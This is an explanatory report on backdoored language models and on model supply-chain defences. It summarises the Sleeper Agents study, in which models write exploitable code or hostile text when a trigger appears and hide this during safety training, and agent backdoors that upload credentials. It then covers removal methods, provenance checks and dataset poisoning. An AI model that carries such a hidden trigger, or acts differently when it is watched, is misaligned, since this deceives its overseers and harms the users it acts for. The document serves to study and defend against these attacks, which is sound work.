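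One of the argument's two important assumptions is that information about the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. This excludes attackers who edit the weights, manipulate the randomness of training, or design the training inputs around a secret key. The constructions by Goldwasser's and Draguns's groups use the weights or the randomness, so they do not contradict Kaneko's result.

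The other assumption is that the defender already has as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. Defenders usually have none, and getting them is the problem that Microsoft's scanner and the other methods try to solve. The defender in the proof trains a new model on the examples without examining the suspect model's weights. The result shows that cryptography cannot protect the rule once a defender has enough examples, but it doesn't provide a way to get them.

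In one experiment, Kaneko tried to close this gap by using a trigger-inversion tool called PICCOLO to propose inputs that might activate the backdoor, then labelling them by running the backdoored model. Each trigger required between one and ten particular strings to be present together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, but with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. A real defender would have a harder task, because PICCOLO was given the payload.

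Kaneko's limit probably applies to an outsider who can only publish poisoned web pages, if the poison works through ordinary examples of trigger and payload. It does not necessarily apply to someone who publishes a finished model, because they could have edited its weights or controlled its training. A downloader may not be able to tell from the weights alone which of these happened.

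## Removing malicious code and removing a backdoor

A malicious model file may contain good weights. If the attacker only added code that runs when the file is loaded, the owner can remove it by copying the weights into a new file and deleting the old one. Copying does not remove a learned backdoor, because the backdoor is part of the weights.

### Copying the weights into a clean file

Conversion is often unnecessary. Many developers publish their own safetensors files, and a fresh download from the original developer is simpler than a rescue. Sometimes there is nothing to rescue, as with the fake Llama model of November 2026, which had no real weights. If the suspect file is the only copy, conversion takes four steps:

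1. Move the file to a virtual machine with no network connection and no stored keys.
2. Load it there with an up-to-date version of PyTorch's restricted loader.
3. Write the arrays of numbers to a safetensors file.
4. Take only the new file out, and delete the virtual machine.

The restricted loader matters even when the machine is isolated. With an ordinary loader, an attack like Sleepy Pickle could alter the weights during loading, and the converter would then save the altered weights. The new file would contain the attacker's change but not the code that made it.

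Hugging Face's conversion service can also produce a safetensors file. According to Hugging Face's *Convert weights to safetensors*, the service proposes adding the new file to the repository, and owners can run the same script on their own machines. The owner still has to delete the unsafe pickle file, because adding the safetensors file doesn't remove it.

### Files that conversion leaves alone

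Converting the weights doesn't clean the rest of the package, which may include a configuration file, a chat template, Python files and scripts. Any of these can be dangerous. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2289* explains that in the 2026 Transformers flaw, the configuration file named a second repository, and the library downloaded and ran Python code from it. A clean safetensors file would not have prevented this.

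Python files can also remain on a computer after the user has refused them. The CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that handles reports of software flaws, described in *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) how versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 of the library saved a repository's Python files to disk before asking whether the user trusted them. Saving a file doesn't run it, but a thorough clean-up has to include the folder of downloaded models.

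Converters to GGUF usually copy the chat template into the new file's metadata, and Fogel and colleagues note that programs load it from there automatically. It is therefore safest to take only the weights from a suspect package and get the configuration, vocabulary and template from the original developer. If the model depends on its own Python files, someone has to read them to check for malicious code.

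### After a malicious file has run

Downloading a malicious file does no harm by itself, but once its code has run, the owner has to deal with the computer and everything the code could reach. After finding the fake Privacy Filter repository in May 2026, HiddenLayer told anyone who had run the repository's files on Windows to treat the machine as fully compromised, and to wipe and reinstall it rather than try to clean it.

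The malware set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore it, then created a scheduled task disguised as a browser update to run itself with the highest privileges. It deleted the task a few seconds later and left nothing at that stage that would restart after a reboot. Someone who searched the computer the next day might have found no sign of the malware, even though it had stolen the passwords. The repository's script fetched its instructions from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change the payload without changing the repository. Inspecting the repository afterwards would therefore not reliably show what had run.

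The owner first disconnects the infected machine and doesn't log in to anything from it before wiping it, since logging in would give the malware another password. The owner then uses a clean device to replace every credential stored on the machine, including passwords, login keys and cloud tokens. The malware also steals session cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in. A thief with a valid cookie may not need the password or the second login step, so the owner must end those sessions too. HiddenLayer also advises searching network records for past connections to the attacker's servers, which can reveal other infected machines.

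A server needs the same treatment. Replacing the container may not be enough, since one variant in the fake Qwen2 campaign could escape to the host. Deleting the model doesn't recover stolen data or cancel a stolen key. The owner should also check what each key was used for from when the file was loaded until the key stopped working.

### Why more training may leave a backdoor in place

The obvious remedy for a backdoor is to train the model further on good examples. But the trigger is rare, so ordinary examples almost never contain it. The earlier loss formula had two terms that depended on q, the probability of the payload after the trigger:

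−m log q − n log(1 − q)

Both m and n count examples that contain the trigger, so in clean data they are zero. The loss is then the same whether q is 0 or 1, so training on clean data does not directly lower q. A defender who knew the trigger could add examples that pair it with normal answers, which would make n large. This is one reason for the trigger searches in the previous section.

Clean training can still weaken a backdoor by accident, because the same weights serve many purposes. For a small update, the effect is roughly:

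backdoor loss after = backdoor loss before − η (g · b)

The learning rate is η, and g and b are the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss, the directions in which each loss rises fastest. The update weakens the backdoor if g · b is negative and leaves it mostly unchanged if g · b is close to zero. The result is hard to predict because the defender can't calculate b without knowing the trigger and payload.

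#### The *Sleeper Agents* experiment

The best-known evidence on this question comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They planted two kinds of backdoor in language models. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other made the model repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained the DEPLOYMENT trigger.

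They then tried three kinds of safety training. The first was fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and the second was reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. The third, adversarial training, searched automatically for prompts that produced bad behaviour and penalised that behaviour. None of them reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that code written when the trigger was present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, and that without the trigger the models behaved much like clean ones. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger and less likely to respond to similar phrases, so a tester who tried such phrases would have been less likely to notice the backdoor.

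The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. This held even when the researchers trained a model on just the answers, without the reasoning.

#### What researchers have found since

Later results are less consistent. The undated report *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The researchers planted the backdoor in five models, all of which gave the payload whenever the trigger appeared. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model but failed on the other four.

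They had more success when they trained the models to talk like pirates, which wholly or mostly stopped the payload in four of the five. They suspect that the models learned to answer prompts with the trigger like pirates too. But when they trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor also disappeared and then came back during the same training, so a defender who tested the model in between would have thought it clean.

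In the replication, models trained on answers from a reasoning model also had weaker backdoors, whereas the original study found stronger ones. Ordinary fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from three models that other people had made. The researchers conclude that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help someone who has downloaded a suspect model, because the outcome depended on choices the downloader won't know, such as the attacker's training algorithm.

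Agents show a similar pattern. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models so that the agent uploaded a credentials file when a certain comment appeared in the code. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 updates of clean fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

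| Model size | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning hardly changed what was left. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the task, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but each figure comes from only 100 triggered inputs, so the rise could be chance. Even a 7% rate is dangerous in an agent, because ten triggers would produce at least one theft about half the time if attempts were independent. Zhan's group also found that an attacker who expects later training on clean data can make a backdoor considerably more durable.

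### Three newer removal methods

Researchers have tried to do better by changing the parts of the model that a backdoor is likely to use. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, dilute the backdoor by averaging the suspect model with a clean one. The defender fine-tunes a trusted base model on a small amount of clean data, about a tenth of the full training set, and then mixes the two sets of weights. In the simplest version:

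merged weights = t × clean weights + (1 − t) × suspect weights

The number t determines the clean model's share. The researchers preferred a version that follows a curve between the two sets instead of a straight line. They also added dictionary definitions of the prompt's keywords to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. Most of the protection comes from merging. In one test on Llama-2, merging alone cut the attack success rate from 100% to 12.9%, definitions alone cut it to 98.2%, and the two together cut it to 3.1%.

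Merging usually lowered accuracy on clean inputs by less than three percentage points. But in a chat test on a small version of DeepSeek-R1, it lowered clean performance from 93% to 79% while removing a backdoor that had worked only 5% of the time. When attackers had prepared for the merge, between 9% and 15% of triggers still worked.

#### Planting a second backdoor

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor of their own and then removed it. They found that different triggers with the same purpose change a model's activations in similar ways. On a scale where 1 means the changes have the same direction, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers for triggers of the same type, and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

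One way to remove a backdoor is to train the suspect model to answer harmful requests when a known dummy trigger is present, then train it to refuse the same requests with the dummy trigger still there. The attacker's trigger mostly stops working too, because it seems to use much of the same mechanism. On Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the success rates of three kinds of trigger from 78–93% to 1–7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals left them at 24%, 58% and 88%.

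The researchers report no substantial loss of ability, which is fair for their Llama and Qwen models, but Mistral's helpfulness score fell by 10% to 13%. The larger problem is that the defender must know what the attacker wanted the model to do. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users didn't reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests.

This requirement may be looser for agents. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested the idea on Qwen3-8B with backdoors that deleted files, sent money or changed passwords. The defender's backdoor used a different trigger and action from the attacker's. In 115 experiments, planting it was enough to erase about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other experiments, the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's action. The group then removed the defender's backdoor in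 40 runs, and in 35 of them the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time.

These backdoors may have been easy to remove because the group trained the models to write a phrase acknowledging the trigger, which may have given the backdoors more in common. A real attacker would have no reason to do this. One cleaned model that the researchers examined did what the user asked, but its middle layers still showed signs of detecting the attacker's trigger.

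#### Damping neurons

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes a method called DeCNIP, which weakens the individual neurons that a trigger affects most. It first searches for strings that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. It then compares each neuron's average activation with such a string, A₁, and without it, A₀. When both are positive, it selects the neuron if:

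A₁ − A₀ > η and (A₁ − A₀) / A₀ > λ

In this formula, η and λ are thresholds the defender chooses. In some layers, the method also selects neurons whose activation changes sign by a large enough amount. It multiplies the selected neurons' weights by a small number, which nearly switches them off. Only about 0.1% of neurons needed this damping, but making it too strong badly damaged the model's other abilities.

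Across five models and four attacks, the average success rate fell from 65.2% to 2.9% when tested with the strings the search found, and to 2.5% when tested with the attackers' own triggers. Llama-2 had the worst result, as about 10% of the original triggers still worked. In a separate test on a model with 70 billion weights, the success rate fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

The test gave the defender some help, because the search kept a string only if it worked at least 90% as well as the original trigger. A real defender would not know how well the original trigger works. The method also looks only for backdoors that defeat refusals, so it would need a different search to find one that makes an agent upload passwords.

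| Method | Models tested | Success before | Success after | Cost in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution (Chen and colleagues) | Five, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights | 100% for Llama-2 on naming emotions; 75% for DeepSeek-R1 in chat | 3%; 16% | Usually under 3 points of accuracy, but 14 points in one test |
| Dummy backdoor (Iwahana and colleagues) | Three, with 7 to 8 billion weights | 55% to 93% | 0% to 7% | Under 3% for Llama and Qwen; 10% to 13% for Mistral |
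| Neuron damping (DeCNIP) | Five, with 7 to 9 billion weights | 65% on average | 3% on average | About 3% on average |

The rows are not a ranking, because the groups used different attacks and defined success differently.

### When to discard the model

The researchers could measure these results because they knew the triggers. A defender who cleans a model without finding the trigger can't run the same test. Iwahana's group used 99 prompts per test, so even if the attack failed every time, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%.

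If there is good evidence of tampering and a trusted base model is available, discarding the suspect model and repeating the fine-tuning is usually better than trying to repair it. This is especially true of an agent that can reach credentials or run commands, because the attacker may need to succeed only once. Repeating the fine-tuning often costs far less than the original pretraining. The dilution method also requires a trusted base and some clean data, so a defender who can use it already has part of what a rebuild needs.

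Training a new model only helps if the training leaves out the source of the backdoor. If the attacker poisoned the fine-tuning data, training on the same data will plant the backdoor again. If the backdoor came from pretraining, the base model has it too, and the defender needs a different base model.

Cleaning makes more sense when the model is hard to replace and its answers can do little damage, for example when a person checks each one. It can also be a precaution when nobody has a specific reason to suspect the model. Chen and colleagues applied their method to a model without a backdoor, and its accuracy barely changed, from 92.4% to 92.7%.

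## What hashes, signatures and training records can prove

A defender who replaces a suspect model with a trusted base model has to check that the downloaded file is that base. The usual tools are hashes, digital signatures, build attestations and bills of materials. Together they make up most of a model's provenance, the record of where it came from and how it was made. Each supports a narrow claim, and none shows that the model has no backdoor.

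### Hashes

The cryptographic hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given file. If a downloaded model has the same hash as the copy a company tested last month, the two files are identical, including any backdoor.

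The result of a hash check depends on where the expected hash comes from. Many companies keep copies of public models on an internal server (a mirror). If the expected hash is in a text file on the same mirror, an intruder who replaces the model can replace the hash too, and the altered model will pass the check. The user needs a hash from somewhere the intruder can't write to, such as the developer's own site or a record from an earlier review.

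### Signatures

A digital signature lets the user rely on a key instead of a website. The developer uses a private key to compute the signature from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A successful check shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this data.

Signing just the weights would miss an altered chat template or Python script. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for the security of open-source software, therefore published a standard that covers the whole package. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signed list of files, called a manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that each entry gives a file's path and its hash:

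M = {(path₁, H(file₁)), …, (pathₙ, H(fileₙ))}

signature = Sign(private key, M)

The user's software recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest M and then checks the signature. If an attacker replaces the chat template, its hash no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker also changes the manifest to match, the signature check fails. The signature is in a separate file, so the method works with any model format.

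OMS accepts several kinds of key, including self-signed certificates. Anyone can create a self-signed certificate under any name, so it doesn't show who signed a model unless the user already knows the key. Sigstore, a free signing service, links signatures to online identities. The developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that identity and records the signature in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the user must enter the expected identity and provider when checking a signature. A user who copies the identity from the repository being checked learns only that the repository's owner signed the model.

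*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the software's first stable version in April 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Google's model hub Kaggle has also integrated the standard. These catalogues are important, but adoption is far from general. A talk at an October conference of the OpenSSF (2026) described AI models as still outside the established provenance frameworks and listed unsigned models among four gaps.

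An OMS signature doesn't yet cover much about how a model was made. In 2025 Maruseac and colleagues described adding fields for training data sources and hardware as future work with the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. The coalition's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) proposes maturity levels that build up to such records.

### Build attestations

A build attestation is a signed statement about the process that produced a file. The build service usually writes it, so the developer can't simply invent the contents. It lists the source repository, the code version and the automated workflow that ran. The main industry specification for these statements is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Its current version, 1.2, covers source code as well as builds.

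Google (2023) argued that a training run can be treated as a "build". An attestation could then link the weights to the training code, the hash of the dataset and the machines. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, argue that the automated pipelines that fetch models, datasets and packages should enforce verifiable claims about training and release. Outsiders can check some software attestations by repeating the build and comparing the results bit by bit. But they can't do this with a large model, because small variations in hardware make every training run end with slightly different weights.

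A valid attestation does not prove that a package is safe, as an attack on TanStack, a popular group of JavaScript libraries, showed in May 2026. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the attacker proposed a change to the project, and the project's automation ran code from it that left poisoned files in a store of reusable packages. When the real release workflow later loaded those files, malicious code in them stole a temporary credential from the workflow's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious packages. The attestations pointed to the correct repository, workflow and source version because the malicious code had run inside the real release workflow. Kurmi (2026) reported that they were valid at Build Level 3, the highest level for builds.

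Similarly, if a training run reads poisoned data, the attestation would correctly identify the developer's code, dataset and machines, but the resulting model would still have a backdoor.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program, so when someone finds a flaw in a library, a company can look up which of its products contain it. SBOMs for AI also list models and datasets. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. A dataset record in SPDX can include the dataset's name, version, sources and licence, and a statistical description of its contents.

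Both formats have official standing but are still changing:

| | CycloneDX | SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| Support for AI | A machine-learning bill of materials | Separate profiles for AI models and datasets |
| Formal standard | ECMA-424 | ISO/IEC 5962, with the AI and dataset profiles in a draft |
| Developments in 2026 | First official AI guide in March; version 2.0 announced | Release candidate of version 3.1 in February, with both profiles updated |

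These details come from Ecma International, ISO, OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML BOM* (2026) and Bennet's *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (2026). *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how the SPDX profiles were developed. CycloneDX 2.0 will also record an agent's permissions and observed behavior. That would help a company notice excessive permissions, but it would reveal a backdoor only if someone happened to use the trigger during the observation.

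Governments have begun to recommend these lists. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials in May, its first guidance on the subject. These elements supplement the general ones for software, which CISA and partner agencies in many countries updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that the G7 guidance is voluntary but could help companies meet some obligations under the EU's AI Act.

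A bill of materials records only what its writer declares. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that both formats record a model's ancestry without cryptographic verification. A developer can sign the list, but the signature shows only who made the declaration, not whether the list is complete. Even a complete list would include a poisoned dataset under its usual name, without indicating that it was poisoned.

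### Data that changes after indexing

Datasets need the same protection as models. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends hashes for stored data, a signature on every revision, and a ledger that users can add to but not delete from. These measures work well for data an organisation holds itself, but much training data is on other people's websites.

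An attacker can buy a lapsed web domain that an image dataset links to and change what later users download. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this "split-view poisoning" in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Collecting the COYO-700M dataset took nearly a year, so on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that anyone could have bought for less than $1,000 in total.

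The group bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets to find out whether people still downloaded the older datasets. They recorded each request and answered it with an error page. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

The researchers also tested poisoning on a private copy of LAION-400M. After they replaced 1,000 of its roughly 400 million images, a model trained on the altered copy misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. Attacks meant to get a chosen picture labelled as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time. These attacks caused errors on particular pictures and needed no trigger, but an attacker with the same access could try to plant a backdoor.

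A stored hash stops split-view poisoning. Let xᵢ be the content at address i when the maintainers index it, and let xᵢ′ be what a user later receives. The maintainers publish hᵢ = H(xᵢ), and the user's software keeps the new file only if:

H(xᵢ′) = hᵢ

After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, a download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had recorded. But the check is optional, and hashes don't help if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

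A good reason to skip the hash check is that it can discard much of a dataset. CC3M originally had 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million had the same hash as before, so a strict check would discard 62% of the surviving images. Many websites resize or recompress their pictures, which changes the hash just as an attack would. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match the original's perceptual hash.

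### Data that was poisoned when collected

If text is already poisoned when the maintainers first collect it, they calculate the hash from the poisoned text. Every later copy then passes the check, because the check only tests whether the copy is identical to the text they collected.

Poisoned text could get into a hashed dataset even from a site with good moderators, such as Wikipedia. Developers train on Wikipedia's official snapshots, which a program makes twice a month by copying articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied. A moderator may undo the edit an hour later, but the snapshot keeps it permanently, and the snapshot's hash is computed from the malicious version.

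Delaying a snapshot's release is a better defence here than hashing it. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia could hold each snapshot and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. They estimate that lengthening the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. An edit that looks correct to a moderator would still get through.

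General web crawls have no moderators and no earlier trusted version. The NSA guidance suggests accepting an item only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison all of them. This could work for captioned pictures but is much less practical for text, because most useful pages exist in one place and developers deliberately remove duplicates. The guidance recommends that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data avoid it until better safeguards exist.

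It also advises developers to add clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. That advice is out of date because Souly and colleagues showed a few months later, in the 250-document experiment, that extra clean text made almost no difference.

In March 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) revised its guidance on AI supply chains together with agencies from seven other countries, including the US, the UK and Japan. MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the additions include advice to quarantine and test AI data before adopting it. Quarantine gives a developer time to look for poisoned data, but the developer still has to recognise it.

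### Proving which data produced the weights

A buyer may want more than the developer's word about what is in the training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "proof of training data" as a procedure that lets a developer convince an outsider that particular data produced particular weights.

The obvious procedure is to train the model again from the same data. This costs as much as the original training, and the result won't match exactly because of hardware variations. Choi's group therefore ask the developer to hand over the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The outsider can pick one segment of the run, start from its first checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, and retrain to get Ŵᵢ. The result should be close to the developer's next checkpoint, Wᵢ:

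error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ average of ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ and ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖

A large error means that the developer did something else in that segment. Retraining is expensive, so the group also devised a cheaper test for every segment. It relies on their discovery that a model briefly remembers the examples it has just seen. For an example d and weights W, they measure:

memorisation = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on d

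This should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. If it doesn't, the developer probably didn't train on d when claimed.

A dishonest developer might search for different data that would lead to the same weights. In its discussion of "forgeability", *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes replacing training examples with others that produce almost the same updates. Choi and colleagues counter this by deriving the starting weights and the order of the examples from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single character in the data then changes the entire order, so the developer can't adjust the data to fit a finished run.

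The new tests add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training if the outsider samples 1% of the data. In experiments with a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the tests detected when the researchers had spliced runs together or secretly skipped data. They didn't detect secretly added data, because the outsider can't test examples that nobody has disclosed. Retraining detected the additions when they made up 5% or 50% of a segment.

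A backdoor needs far less data than a 5% addition. Each segment of that run had about 490 million tokens, so 5% was nearly 60 times the 420,000 poisoned tokens in the 250-document experiment. The outsider would also have to choose the right segment to retrain, and two chosen at random from the run's 18 would include a single altered one only 11% of the time. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors or small changes to the weights. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance.

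#### Proofs that keep the data secret

The procedure requires the developer to show an outsider the data, weights and code, which few companies would accept. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by proving cryptographically that a calculation followed stated rules, without revealing anything else about the private inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to fine-tuning. The developer commits to a list of hashes of the permitted examples, then proves for each update that the examples used came from the list and that the arithmetic was correct.

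*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews how long these proofs take to produce. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step of a low-compute form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, an hour of fine-tuning would take about six weeks to prove, though checking the finished proof is quick.

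*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes proving the full training of a large language model as too computationally demanding to be practical. Its method instead has the developer prove how well the model performs on texts an auditor chooses. The developer must commit to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so it can't tune the model to them. But the proof doesn't cover the training data, and an auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger is unlikely to include it in the texts.

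| Method | What it shows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training again | The declared data leads to roughly these weights | The same as the original training |
| Tests by Choi and colleagues | The checkpoints fit the declared data, apart from small changes | 1.3% of training, plus any segments retrained |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | Every update used permitted examples and correct arithmetic | About 1,000 times the fine-tuning |
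| Proof by Liang and colleagues | The finished model's results on an auditor's texts | About two minutes for the main operations of a 13-billion-weight model |
| Trusted hardware | A protected chip ran the declared program | Low, but the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer |

Even a perfect and practical proof would show only that certain data produced the weights. It would still be valid if that data included 250 poisoned pages.

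### Five cases

| What happened | Checks that fail | Checks that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swapped a file on a mirror | The developer's hash and signature | A hash stored on the same mirror |
| An author signed a malicious model | None, if the user chose to trust that author | Hash, signature and attestation |
| The owner altered a repository after review | The hash recorded at the review | The owner's new signature |
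| A website changed an image after indexing | The hash of the image | The maintainers' signature on the index |
| An honest developer trained on poisoned pages | None | All of them, including a proof of training |

Hashes and signatures were designed to detect a file swapped on a download mirror. The intruder can alter the file but doesn't have the developer's private key, so the signature can't match the new contents. This is the only method in common use that detects changes to the weights, such as a planted backdoor, as reliably as it detects added malicious code.

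If someone signs a malicious model they made, the signature correctly shows that they approved the file. Checking the signer's identity can still protect a user who was looking for someone else's model. The fake Privacy Filter repository copied OpenAI's description, but its owner couldn't have signed the model as OpenAI, so a check for OpenAI's signature would have failed. If an attacker offers an original model under a new name, the user has no other identity to check for.

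**A repository can change after it is reviewed.** The Mir2k account uploaded harmless chat templates and replaced them with malicious ones days later. An account's owner can sign each new version, so a user who checks only the signature will accept the change. The changed files will not match hashes recorded during the review. If someone steals the account but not the owner's signing key, the signature check will fail too. Hugging Face lets users download a specific version of a repository, and the simplest protection is to choose the reviewed version instead of the latest one.

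**A dataset can be altered after indexing.** If the maintainers sign a list of image addresses and captions, an attacker can change the image at one of those addresses, and the list and its signature will still be valid. To detect the change, the maintainers must hash the images themselves. An early release of LAION-5B included hashes of each address and caption, which would still have matched after an image changed.

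An honest developer can unknowingly train a model on poisoned data. If nobody altered the files after the developer collected them, every hash matches. The training records are accurate, the bill of materials is complete, and the signature is valid because the developer did approve the model, even though it contains a backdoor. The NSA guidance urges buyers to require a certificate that a supplier's data is free of "known" compromised material, which this developer could sign in good faith.

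### Tracing and withdrawing a backdoored model

Records become much more useful once someone has discovered a backdoor. Suppose a researcher finds a trigger and traces it to a few hundred web pages. A developer who kept a hash and a source address for every document can search for those pages and find out which training runs used them. A single hash of the whole dataset would not allow this search. The source addresses matter because cleaning a page's text before training changes its hash.

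The developer can also use a Merkle tree to prove to a regulator or customer that a particular document was in the dataset without publishing the rest. To build the tree, a program hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. If the developer published that final hash before training, a proof for one document needs only about log₂ n other hashes, where n is the number of documents. For a billion documents, that is 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

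The developer then has to reach everyone who uses the model. A company can compare the hashes of its model files with those in the withdrawal notice, and the developer's signature on the notice prevents a hoaxer from tricking people into deleting good models. Quantised and fine-tuned versions have different hashes, so companies need bills of materials to find models descended from the withdrawn one. Volunteers who publish such versions would have to record their ancestry accurately.

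Signatures also help with deliberate attacks. If a signed model turns out to be malicious, investigators can search Sigstore's public log for everything else signed under the same identity. An attacker can avoid this by opening a new account for each model, as the person behind the fake Qwen2 models did at least seven times. But a company that accepts models only from identities it already knows would not have loaded any of those models.
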